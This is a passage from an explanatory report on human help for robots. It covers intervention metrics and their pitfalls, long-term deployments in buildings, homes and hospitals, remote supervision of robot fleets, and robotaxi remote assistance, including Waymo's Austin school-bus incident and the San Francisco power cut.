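In three real tasks, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of the stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. This measures partial progress, so the share of tasks it finished may be lower. It needed only a few corrections per task, although Bahety and colleagues give the number as five to eight in their introduction and three to six in their account of the real tests. In a simulated task with a coffee machine, the robot reached 84% success with eight corrections, while retraining the VLA on a larger number of corrections reached only 28%. The system had an advantage in simulation because it could use the simulator's own physics to predict the result of each movement.

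The method can't help when all the proposed movements are bad, or when the rule depends on something the cameras can't measure, such as how hard the gripper is squeezing. A program can also match every recorded correction and still express the wrong rule. For example, if a handful of corrections all keep a mug both upright and away from the edge of the table, they may not show which of the two the person cared about.

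### Does needing less help mean being safer?

Developers often use a falling intervention rate as a sign of progress. In HIL-SERL's training it fell to zero as the policies became reliable. But the rate depends on the supervisor as well as the robot:

interventions = errors that the supervisor catches + needless interventions

Errors that nobody catches don't appear in it. Suppose a delivery robot improves over six months while its supervisor, who now sees fewer problems, pays less attention:

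| Per 1,000 deliveries | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the robot | 100 | 60 |
| Errors the supervisor catches | 90 | 30 |
| Needless interventions | 20 | 10 |
| Total interventions | 110 | 40 |
| Errors that nobody catches | 10 | 30 |

The robot makes fewer errors and the intervention rate falls by almost two-thirds, but three times as many errors go uncorrected. Automation bias makes this a realistic risk.

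The rate at which a robot needs help can also fall because its work gets easier. For example, a robot might need help with 2% of easy orders and 20% of hard ones. If hard orders drop from half of its work to a tenth, the overall rate falls from 11% to 3.8%, even though the robot has learned nothing. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the robot's starting position and the layout of objects the same for each trial within a round. A company can do something similar by repeating a fixed set of test tasks after every update.

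HIL-SERL, Sirius and BEE all measure the share of steps under human control, so an operator who learns to fix mistakes twice as fast will roughly halve that share without any change in the robot. The share can also rise when the robot improves. If a person controls the arm for 2 seconds of a 20-second task, the share is 10%, but if the robot then does its own part twice as fast, the same 2 seconds make up 18% of the time. Counting takeovers per task avoids both problems, though it treats a brief nudge and a full rescue as equal.

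Zhao and colleagues report a case in which the training method with less human intervention produced the worse robot. When they trained the charger policy with DAgger, the operator controlled 7.8% of the steps, compared with 12.2% for BEE, though they warn that the two rates aren't directly comparable. After the robot learned from the corrections, its success rate fell from 90% to 63.3% with DAgger and rose to 100% with BEE.

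Corrections can also teach a robot bad behaviour, because people don't always give good ones. Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the task, and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. Yet RECAP labels every correction as good, and Sirius gives each one extra weight. Sirius also depends on the supervisor's timing, because it discards what the robot did just before a takeover. If someone takes 4 seconds to react, the first half of the mistake stays in the training data as normal behaviour. If they take over when nothing is wrong, Sirius discards good behaviour and may teach the robot an unnecessary detour. Someone should therefore check corrections before the robot learns from them, especially those from a new operator.

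A high success rate under supervision is weak evidence of what a robot can do alone. Liu and colleagues report that their human-robot teams always completed the task, even in the first round, when the policies often couldn't complete it alone. Luo and colleagues similarly note that HG-DAgger's success rate during training overstated the policy's ability because people kept intervening. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) therefore reports the policy's success alone separately from its success with human help. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which compares a newer method with HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL, also tests the finished policies without human help.

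Even a test without help can miss rare errors, and so can the training data. An error that happens once in 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 recorded ones, so the robot will probably have no correction to learn from. Careful supervisors make these examples even rarer because they rightly take over early, so the robot never reaches the later, more dangerous part of the failure.

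An intervention rate also doesn't distinguish minor errors, such as a crooked label, from serious ones, such as a crushed finger. Gao and colleagues recommend reporting the number of safety incidents separately, along with how often the robot recovers from failure. People can also stage failures that are rare but serious. Bahety and colleagues did this in simulation by steering the robot towards the steam handle of a coffee machine in ten new scenes. A rule learned from a single correction prevented the collision every time.

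## What have long deployments in buildings, factories and homes shown?

Long deployments have shown that some robots can work for weeks with nobody watching them, as long as people nearby are willing to help and a technician is on call. Published figures often leave out much of that help.

### Why short demonstrations mislead

If a robot needs rescuing once every 20 working hours on average, it has about a 95% chance of getting through a one-hour demonstration without a rescue, but only about a 14% chance of getting through a 40-hour week.

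Longer use also brings problems that nobody would stage in a trial, such as a decorator switching the robot off. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends logging missed dockings, network drops, clocks that drift apart and the time taken to recover from each failure. Long deployments can also show whether a robot remains valuable once it is no longer new, and how much work its alerts create for carers.

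A demonstration may not reveal whether a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers. Three, all from the company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was working autonomously, and five came with no indication either way.

### Measuring long-term autonomy

Researchers use several measures, each with its own blind spot.

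| Measure | Definition | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between interventions | Distance travelled alone, divided by the number of interventions | Long empty corridors raise it |
| Mean time between interventions | Time spent working alone, divided by the number of interventions | Standing still can raise it |
| Autonomy percentage | Time spent working alone, as a share of the time available for work | Useless work still counts |
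| Task completion | Tasks finished, as a share of tasks attempted | It may include tasks finished with help |
| Total system lifetime | Time until the robot fails for good or an expert has to step in unasked | Help that the robot requests doesn't count |

The share of work a robot does alone can differ depending on whether it is measured by distance or time. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), a walking robot that surveyed trees navigated alone for over 80% of the distance and over 90% of the time. People probably drove it faster than it drove itself. Most interventions were shorter than 20 seconds or 5 metres.

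### CoBots and help from bystanders

In 2011, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University set out to have a team of robots travel 1,000 km through ordinary buildings. Their four CoBots, wheeled robots without arms, reached that distance on 18 November 2014. Biswas and Veloso (2016), in *The 1,000-km Challenge*, report 3,199 deployments on 12 floors, averaging 24 minutes each. The robots escorted visitors and carried objects, mostly with nobody monitoring them.

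A CoBot couldn't press a lift button or pick up a parcel, so it asked whoever was nearby for help. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes an early version that guided visitors to meetings. It asked for help when its chance of success fell below a threshold, so it always asked at doors, which it had no chance of opening. It also asked where it was if its position estimates were too spread out, or if two likely positions called for different next moves.

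If nobody helped, the robot emailed the researchers. One robot did this after waiting more than five minutes at a lift, and another did it after someone blocked its corridor with cardboard boxes. The researchers responded by slowing the robots outside that person's office to reduce the noise.

The published intervention rate counts only the times an operator had to correct a robot's estimate of its own location, so it excludes all of this help. Operators made 222 such corrections in 196 deployments (about 6%). More than 80% of the corrections came within the first 500 metres, largely because the operator had entered the starting position inaccurately. Operators also found it hard to enter the right position when they tried again, so some robots soon needed another correction.

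The rate of corrections varied a lot between floors. On one floor, where unmapped tables and chairs hid the mapped walls, 20% of deployments needed a correction, compared with 4% on the floor that the robots used most. In 2014 the team introduced a method that could also use unmapped objects to track the robot's movement. The mean distance between corrections rose from 0.62 km to 4.42 km on the floor with the unmapped furniture, and from 4.79 km to 8.13 km overall.

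### STRANDS and the causes of long-run failures

CoBots couldn't recharge themselves, so each run lasted hours at most. The European project STRANDS aimed for runs lasting weeks. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes two deployments at a security company's offices in England and two at a care home in Vienna. At the offices, the robots mapped rooms and checked whether fire doors were open. At the care home, they guided visitors, displayed information for residents and joined walking therapy sessions.

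| Deployment | Longest system lifetime | Autonomy percentage | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care, 2014 | 7 days 3 hours | 39% | 27.9 km |
| Security, 2014 | 6 days 19 hours | 18% | 20.6 km |
| Care, 2015 | 15 days 6 hours | 54% | 23.4 km |
| Security, 2015 | 28 days | 51% | 44.3 km |

Lifetime alone doesn't measure how much a robot works. In the first security deployment, the robot once stayed available for almost a week, but across the deployment it spent only 18% of its permitted working time performing tasks.

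Most of the failures in 2014 came from software that crashed or froze. The team made the software sturdier for 2015 and recorded seven runs that year. Two ended because of bugs in the team's own software, four because of faults in other software or hardware, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

The robots still ran into problems every day. A monitor tried to fix each navigation failure by retrying, backing up or asking somebody for help. In 2015, 707 of 1,700 recovery attempts worked. An attempt counted as successful only if no further failure occurred within a minute or a metre.

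When something pressed the robot's bumper, a safety switch cut the drive and the robot had to ask someone to push it clear. It made 325 of these requests in the two 2015 deployments, and 177 led to a recovery. That is nearly three a day. None of those pushes ended a "system lifetime", because the helpers weren't experts intervening without being asked.

### Sobi's 16 days

In *Sobi*, Stuede, Westermann and colleagues (2021) report more fully on who helped their robot. During the pandemic, Sobi patrolled one floor of a university building in Hannover and asked people without masks to put one on. It covered 66.6 km in 16 days, including weekends when it didn't patrol. On average, it moved for 69% of an eight-hour working day and spent most of the remaining time charging.

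The robot Sobi could message a list of supervisors for help. They opened a link and either steered it using its cameras or marked its position on a map. It needed help nine times, and each request usually took under a minute. Requests were more common when doors that had been closed during mapping were open, or when closed fire doors or obstacles blocked the way.

Supervisors also had to step in four times without a request. Twice the software failed to send the signal to recharge, and once several programs kept restarting in a loop. The fourth time, Sobi failed to dock with its charger and shut down, so somebody had to go and switch it on. It docked on its other 27 attempts.

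Sobi couldn't have requested help for most of these four failures because they affected the software meant to detect or respond to problems. Even when a robot can call a supervisor, someone still needs to notice if it has stopped communicating.

### Hospitals and care homes

Hospital robots now work on a much larger scale. Diligent Robotics' Moxi, a robot with an arm, delivers medicines, supplies and lab samples. Diligent's new owner, Serve Robotics, reports in *Welcoming Diligent Robotics* that more than 25 US hospital facilities use Moxi.

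In a company announcement, Diligent Robotics (2024) reported over 110,000 lift rides "without human intervention". This shows extensive use, but it doesn't give a success rate because the count excludes failed rides. A robot that failed one ride in eleven would also reach 110,000 completed rides, with 11,000 failures.

*On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings* gives success rates for a different robot that opens doors and uses lifts:

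| Task | Care home | Office building |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job | 88.6% of 79 | 80.0% of 40 |
| Lift ride | 93.2% of 44 | 88.0% of 25 |
| Door | 94.8% of 115 | 88.1% of 42 |

With an arm, a robot doesn't have to ask a bystander for help at every door, but the arm adds a new way to fail. In the office building, about one in eight door attempts failed. Freeing a robot from a doorway may take more of a person's time than holding the door for it.

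Much of the help that robots get in hospitals takes up nurses' time. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) notes that researchers rarely treat staff time as a limited resource that robots compete for. It cites a study by Mutlu and Forlizzi in which staff in one hospital unit welcomed a delivery robot and staff in another resented the same robot, depending on their workload and how much it interrupted them.

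Counting the trips robots make also exaggerates the time they save. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) points out that an automated trip doesn't necessarily give a nurse an unbroken period to spend on patients. Suppose a robot makes ten six-minute trips in a shift that a nurse would otherwise make. That frees an hour, but in ten short pieces. If the nurse spends two minutes on each delivery, loading the robot or signing for the drug, the saving falls to 40 minutes.

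The Robot Report gives Moxi's average task time as 20 to 26 minutes, which is fine for routine supplies but could be too slow for an urgent drug. Someone would then have to fetch the drug on foot, and an intervention log might not include that trip.

Good evidence from hospitals is still scarce. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* found that few assistive robots intended for hospitals had been through long field tests. One exception was a robot that delivered medication to two units during a 125-day pilot.

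### Pavements and outdoor paths

*Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) describes a trial on and around a university campus with robots that appeared uncertain. In 15.5 hours, 29 passers-by stepped in to help, or about one every half-hour. A path with 28 passers-by a minute produced fewer helpers (1.8 an hour) than a quieter pavement with 7 a minute (2.2 an hour).

Researchers were secretly controlling the robots, so the study measures how willing people are to help a delivery robot, not how often one needs help. That willingness might fade as people get used to the robots. Companies that rely on this help are using the time of people who aren't their customers or employees.

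Strangers also can't solve every problem. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot completed all six runs of an outdoor course, each over an hour long, but the operator walking with it had to intervene in two of them.

In one case, a misplaced traffic cone blocked the route near a road crossing. The team had turned off obstacle avoidance there to keep the robot from swerving into the road, so the operator moved the cone. In the other, a parked truck blocked the way, and going round it meant entering the oncoming lane at a blind spot. The robot couldn't detect fast-moving cars, so the operator pressed the emergency stop. A passer-by could have moved the cone, but might not have known that the robot was about to do something dangerous in the second case.

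Commercial delivery robots also depend on paid workers whom the public rarely notices. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) points to studies of this work, which includes maintenance and supervision.

### Warehouses and factories

Warehouses can make human help part of the workflow. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review that draws on company reports, Amazon has more than a million robots, and its picking robot with a sense of touch signals workers to take over items it can't handle. Workers are already there to do this, and a delay of a few minutes does little harm.

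*Stow* (2025) compares robots and people at another Amazon job, putting items into fabric storage pods. In March 2025, the robots stowed 224 items an hour and people working on the same floor stowed 243. People stowed small items quickly but were slower with large items and with bins that required crouching or a stepladder. The paper estimates that if robots filled only the top rows, people would work 4.5% faster and no longer need stepladders.

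This divides the work well, because each side gets the part it does better. But items per hour doesn't include the time technicians spend clearing jams or picking up dropped goods. To know whether the robots save labour, Amazon would have to add that time to the comparison.

Factory figures can be even harder to interpret. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites Figure's report that its humanoids worked ten-hour shifts at BMW and helped produce more than 30,000 cars. The deployment was much longer than the two-week Siemens packaging trial, but these figures don't show how often people had to step in.

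### Assisted feeding

A person who can't move their arms may value a feeding robot even if it needs a lot of help. *FEAST* (2025) tested one with two people in their homes, at three meals each. Both people adapted the system to their needs and preferences. Six meals are too few to measure how often the system fails.

In another trial, six people with motor impairments each ate a meal with a robot arm that they controlled through a web app. Over 137 bites, they resolved 47 problems themselves, for example by retrying after the fork missed. Researchers stepped in 24 times, or about once every six bites, to move a plate, straighten the fork or restart software. A typical bite took 1 to 2.5 minutes, compared with less than 30 seconds for someone without a disability.

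One of the six then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. At six of the meals, it brought at least 80% of the bites to his mouth autonomously. Poor lighting sometimes made its face detection unreliable, and he didn't want the fork near his eyes, so he found a resting position from which he could bring the fork to his mouth by pressing one button to turn a single joint. On another occasion, light reflecting off his forehead disrupted the software, so a carer put a cap on him.

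He had to keep his attention on the robot because it made mistakes, so he gave up on working while he ate. His carers had more freedom during the meal, and one of them did the laundry. But researchers set up the robot and cut up the food, and he expected his carers to go back to feeding him if they had to do much of that themselves. He still found it empowering to choose each bite.

### Humanoids and privacy at home

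In the feeding trial, the man being fed could take control himself, but a stranger controls 1X's humanoid robot NEO. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reports that NEO is on sale for $20,000 but is operated by someone wearing a virtual-reality headset.

Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gives an alternative price of $499 a month and notes privacy concerns. An operator steering a robot around a kitchen has to see the room, including what is on the table and anyone who walks in. The buyer may have agreed to this, but children, guests and cleaners probably haven't.

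How much privacy owners lose depends on how often operators connect and what they can see. A robot that needs one minute of help a week exposes much less than one that an operator steers through every chore. Owners would also need to know when an operator is connected, which rooms are off limits and whether the company keeps the recordings. The company has a reason to keep them, because recordings of people steering a robot are useful training data.

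Remote operators also cost the company money. If an operator costs $20 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription pays for about 25 hours, less than an hour a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. The company therefore has a strong incentive to make the robot more autonomous. NEO's hardware may be more advanced than its software. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes its touch-sensitive hands but argues that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

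### What causes interventions in different settings

In offices and care homes, most everyday trouble comes from the surroundings. Doors, desks, carpets and people get in the robot's way, and it can often recover by waiting or backing up. But the failures that end long runs are mostly software or hardware faults. Such faults, which better navigation wouldn't have prevented, ended six of the seven STRANDS runs in 2015 and caused at least three of Sobi's four unrequested interventions.

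These faults can also be expensive to fix. *Introducing M* (2026), which presents a social robot for long studies, notes that such robots rarely support remote maintenance, so somebody has to visit.

Robots that handle objects often have trouble with the objects themselves. A piece of food rolls away, or a warehouse item doesn't suit the gripper. Outdoors, traffic is the greatest danger, and a robot that can't detect a fast car needs a person with it to watch for them.

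People also cause interventions. CoBot operators entered the wrong starting position, someone left a cone in the wrong place, and a decorator turned off a robot that was working normally. A company can prevent some of these errors with clear labels and a better start-up procedure, which are much cheaper than a new policy.

### Designed help and rescue

Some human help is designed into the robot's plan from the start, such as pressing a lift button for a CoBot, while other help is a rescue after the plan has failed, such as pushing a STRANDS robot off an obstacle.

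As a robot becomes more reliable, it needs fewer rescues but just as much help with the steps it can't do itself. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips a day, needs someone to press a lift button on every trip and gets stuck on 10 of them. If engineers halve the failures, rescues fall to 5 a day, but people still press the button 100 times. If the hospital then doubles the number of trips, button presses rise to 200. Connecting the robot to the lift's controls would prevent more interruptions than any improvement in its navigation.

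Designed help is usually safer because the robot stops at a known place and waits. But it still takes someone's time, and it can fail when nobody is around. For example, a CoBot waiting at a lift at night needs a rescue if nobody comes to help.

### Why published rates are seldom comparable

As in the hospital delivery example, the rate depends on what counts as an intervention. Sobi's published log is detailed enough to show how much:

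| What counts as an intervention | Number | Distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested human help | 4 | 16.7 km |
| Requested human help | 9 | 7.4 km |
| All human help | 13 | 5.1 km |
| All human help and automatic recoveries | 368 | 0.18 km |

A company could truthfully publish any of these figures, and the highest is about 90 times the lowest. The CoBots' figure of 8.13 km between location corrections is higher than Sobi's 5.1 km, but it leaves out lift buttons, emails and every other kind of help. Dividing the CoBots' total distance by all 222 corrections gives about 4.5 km, which is below the published averages for both the old and new methods, so those averages must use a different calculation.

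Other researchers count timeouts as interventions, even when no operator chose to step in. *Habilis-β* (2026) runs a robot on the same task for about an hour and records an intervention whenever an operator stops the robot or a cycle exceeds its time limit. A longer time limit would lower the intervention rate even if the robot performed no better.

How reliable a robot appears also depends on which hours are counted. Sobi's mean system lifetime was 56.7 hours, including nights on the charger, but it needed help that it hadn't requested about once every 16 hours of driving.

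Even with identical definitions, the buildings would differ. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* warns that results from one hospital don't transfer to another unless the workflow and resources are comparable. The CoBots needed corrections five times as often on one floor as on another, with the same robots and the same operators' rules. A hospital that wants to know how much help a robot will need should therefore run it on its own wards for several weeks and log how many minutes each request, rescue and repair takes and whose time it uses.

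## How does one person supervise many machines from a distance?

One person can supervise many machines if each machine rarely needs help, each request takes little time, and a machine can wait safely for an answer. This is most likely to fail when many machines need help at once.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can serve. It depends on how long a robot works unaided, *N*, and how long a person then spends helping it, *I*:

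fan-out = (*N* + *I*) / *I*

Suppose a delivery robot works alone for 19 minutes on average and then needs a minute of help. Each robot takes up one minute of a person's time in every 20, so one person could in theory serve 20 robots. But *I*, the time each interaction takes, also has to include opening the camera feed, working out what the robot was doing, and checking that it has started moving again. If that adds a minute, fan-out falls to about 10.

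Either doubling the time between requests or halving the length of each request would raise fan-out from 20 to 39 here. Shortening requests may be much easier, because a clearer screen can save half a minute without any change to the robot.

### Queues

A fan-out of 20 assumes that the robots take turns. In practice two will sometimes get stuck together, and one has to wait. If requests from these robots arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing calculation gives these averages for one supervisor:

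| Robots | Supervisor busy | Wait before help starts | Time each robot spends working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 14 seconds | 94% |
| 10 | 48% | 41 seconds | 92% |
| 15 | 70% | 1 min 31 s | 88% |
| 20 | 87% | 3 min 5 s | 82% |

With 20 robots, the average wait for help is three times as long as the help. That may be fine for a cart in a wide corridor but not for a car in a traffic lane, so the number of machines one person can supervise in practice depends on how long a machine can safely wait.

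Requests get answered much faster when supervisors share a queue. If one supervisor handles one-minute requests from a large fleet and is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four minutes. If ten equally busy supervisors share a queue, the average wait drops to about 12 seconds, because one of them is usually free.

That works only while the machines get stuck for unrelated reasons. Suppose those ten supervisors, who can handle 10 requests a minute, normally receive 8, and a snowstorm doubles that to 16 for half an hour. By the end, 180 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 18 minutes to reach a person. Once the rate returns to normal, the team can clear only two extra requests a minute, so the backlog lasts another hour and a half. A real backlog would be limited because a stuck robot makes no new requests, but the robot also does no work while it waits.

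### Choosing which robot to help, and who should help it

Answering requests in order of arrival is simple, but a robot blocking a fire exit may have to wait behind one with a harmless problem. Fleet-DAgger, a family of methods that Ryan Hoque and colleagues published in 2022, ranks robots by priority and assigns human supervisors to those at the top. In the team's preferred version, robots that have already broken a constraint come first, and the ranking also depends on how uncertain a robot's policy is and how likely the robot is to fail. The supervisors' corrections train a policy that the whole fleet shares, so correcting one robot can prevent the same mistake in the others.

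Hoque and colleagues measured how much the fleet achieved for each unit of human help. In simulations with 100 robots, their method did up to 8.8 times as well as the alternatives. Their physical test was much smaller, with two people remotely helping four robot arms push blocks.

It also matters who answers. A remote operator can find a hidden medicine box on camera, but can't pick up one that is too big for the gripper. A colleague in the room can do both, but has other work. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, present a method called ARFA that chooses between them. It rates each failure for physical demand, mental demand and urgency, and learns from experience what each operator can handle. The failure goes to the operator with the highest score:

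score = capability × (*u*(1 + *τ*) / (1 + *u*) − workload)

Here *u* is the urgency, from 0 to 1. *τ* measures the operator's past speed as one minus the ratio of their average time to a fixed limit. Workload is the operator's share of all the time spent on failures so far.

Suppose the limit is 100 seconds. The local operator has a capability of 1, averages 30 seconds, and has done 60% of the work. The remote operator has a capability of 0.8, averages 65 seconds, and has done 40%. For a very urgent failure (*u* = 1), the local operator gets the job with a score of 0.25 against 0.22. For a minor one (*u* = 0.2), the remote operator gets it with −0.14 against −0.32. When scores are negative, the formula can favour the less able person, because a lower capability brings the score closer to zero.

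Ten pairs of people tried ARFA with a nursing robot, solving Sudoku puzzles while it fetched medicines. The researchers staged the robot's failures. Compared with random assignment, ARFA cut the average total time the robot spent waiting for a fix from 313 to 258 seconds and raised the share of failures fixed in time from 69% to 85%. Participants solved puzzles at the same speed under both methods.

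But random assignment is easy to beat. Local operators fixed at least 99% of their failures in time under both methods, while remote operators managed only 55% even with ARFA. A simple rule that favoured local operators might have fixed more failures in time but interrupted those operators more. ARFA also can't choose a person until the problem has been diagnosed, and Genua and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for fatigue.

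### A Waymo request, step by step

Robotaxi companies run remote assistance on a far larger scale than these experiments. Much of the public detail comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the driverless-truck company's remote staff can advise a truck but can't drive it. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

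Waymo's letter describes the process in more detail:

1. The car encounters something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. The system assigns the request to a free agent who is certified for that type of question.
3. The car stays in control and keeps trying to resolve the problem. Waymo says that in the "vast majority" of cases it succeeds before the agent answers.
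4. Otherwise, the agent answers a question or suggests a path. The average time from request to response is "a matter of seconds".
5. The car checks the suggestion against current conditions, and can follow, delay or reject it. In one case, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.
6. The agent returns to the pool, and the next request may come from any other car.

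Agents don't watch particular cars between requests. This makes the shared queue possible but also means nobody in the pool is responsible for noticing a car that is making a mistake without asking for help.

The requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to finding a way around an obstacle. About half of Waymo's agents are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in two cities in the Philippines. A US-based team handles collisions, police and towing.

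### Tesla's brief remote driving

Tesla's agents can do more. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, reboot its systems and change its destination. If everything else fails, they can drive it remotely. Tesla's letter says they can take control at up to 2 mph and drive at up to 10 mph, but elsewhere it says they can take control only when the car is stationary.

Tesla's reason is that a car stuck in a bad place can move without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool for getting a stopped car from a fast traffic lane onto the shoulder. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

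Remote driving takes an agent's full attention, so frequent use would lower fan-out. It also depends much more on the connection than advice does.

### How much the delay matters

Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which presents the results of the senator's investigation, gives these one-way delays:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
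| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

In remote driving, the video has to reach the agent and the command has to travel back to the car. If each trip takes 250 ms, a car travelling at 30 mph covers almost 7 metres during the delay, not counting the agent's reaction time. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, it covers just over 2 metres. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

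The office also criticises Waymo for using agents overseas, where the delay is two-thirds longer. Waymo replies that network routes matter more than physical distance, and that its two US centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. The overseas connection adds a fifth of a second to the round trip, which makes little difference to a stopped car that waits several seconds for a person to read a question. It would matter if the car needed the answer to avoid a crash, but Waymo says it doesn't use remote assistance for that.

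### What Waymo's staffing figures reveal

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a company post dated 17 February, reports about 70 agents on duty at any time, 3,000 cars, and over four million miles a week. That works out as:

3,000 cars ÷ 70 agents ≈ 43 cars per agent

4,000,000 miles ÷ (70 agents × 168 hours) ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour

It would take almost 300 full-time employees to keep 70 people on duty around the clock, before allowing for holidays and breaks.

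Forty-three isn't the fan-out, because many of the cars are parked or charging. If they average 15 mph when driving, roughly 1,600 are on the move at a time, or 23 per agent. The figures don't reveal how often cars request help either, because that depends on how busy the agents are and how long each request takes:

| Time spent on requests | Length of each request | Requests per agent-hour | Miles between requests |
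|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 seconds | 180 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 30 seconds | 60 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 30 seconds | 12 | 28 |
| 10% | 60 seconds | 6 | 57 |

All four rows are consistent with Waymo's figures, yet the rate in the first row is 30 times the rate in the last. The true rate could lie outside this range. The table also covers only requests that take up an agent's time, not those the car resolves before anyone looks at them. The 70 agents include the team that deals with collisions, whose work has little to do with routine questions.

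The ratio has probably changed since February. Waymo was operating in six US cities then, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) put the number at 15 in August. With the 4,488 driverless cars covered by November's recalls, 70 agents would mean 64 cars per agent. Waymo would need about 105 agents on duty to keep the February ratio.

### The rate that all seven companies withheld

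Markey asked each company how often its vehicles start a remote session and what share of sessions change the vehicle's plan. None gave the rate.

| Company | Reason |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The rate varies, and operating details are commercially sensitive |
| May Mobility | The rate changes constantly, has no standard definition, and is confidential |
| Motional | None given |
| Nuro | Details could harm security or privacy, or reveal confidential information |
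| Tesla | Some answers would reveal trade secrets |
| Waymo | The rate is a trade secret, and the raw number isn't a useful measure of performance |
| Zoox | None given |

Motional disclosed that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. The drop suggests the cars got better at avoiding obstacles, but it doesn't show whether they need less help overall, because the total number of remote interactions could have risen.

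The office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent human guidance would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the public needs to know how often it happens to judge the safety risks. The office is most concerned about Tesla, whose agents can drive the cars remotely.

A company could address May Mobility's fair point about definitions by publishing the rate for each type of request along with its definition. California's transport regulator already defines something similar, a "stoppage event", as a stop of at least two minutes in which a vehicle can't proceed without outside help. Waymo reports these every quarter, though it normally claims confidentiality for the data.

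Publishing the request rate would help outsiders estimate how close a company's agents are to being overwhelmed. That is a better safety argument for publishing it than judging how well the cars drive. Frequent requests don't prove that a car drives badly, since Waymo's cars send some as a precaution.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The senator's office also doubts the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It cites the Austin case of 12 January 2026, in which a Waymo car sent a remote agent a query about whether a school bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

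The bus was picking up children at about 7:55 am, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus, and a fourth passed before the agent replied. When the Waymo car drove on, another vehicle followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including the Waymo car, which had initially done better than most of the traffic around it by stopping.

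Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing wasn't the cause. A delay of a fraction of a second probably wasn't either, since the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't report what the agent could see, how long they took to answer, or why they got it wrong.

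The car's ability to reject advice probably helped little here, because it had requested help with something it couldn't determine reliably. It can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist there, but when it can't determine whether a bus's signals are active, it has much less evidence for overruling a person who says they aren't.

Wrongly saying "no" is also much more dangerous than wrongly saying "yes", because the car may drive towards children crossing the road instead of just waiting a little longer than necessary. Waymo could therefore require a second agent to confirm a "no", although two people looking at the same unclear image might make the same mistake.

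Waymo had finished installing its software fix for school buses almost two months earlier, on 17 November. The fix was for cars that moved off to get out of a bus's way, so it couldn't be expected to help once an agent had told a car that the bus's signals were off.

NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into Waymo's fix for school-bus violations covers 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix, but not how many involved remote assistance. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has received no school-bus citation since March, which is encouraging, though police don't witness every violation.

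### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Many requests had to wait for an answer, unlike in Austin, where the problem was a wrong answer to one request.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and the delayed responses added to congestion.

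According to the timeline in Waymo's (2026) filing to California's transport regulator, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Waymo began recalling some cars at about 3 pm because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

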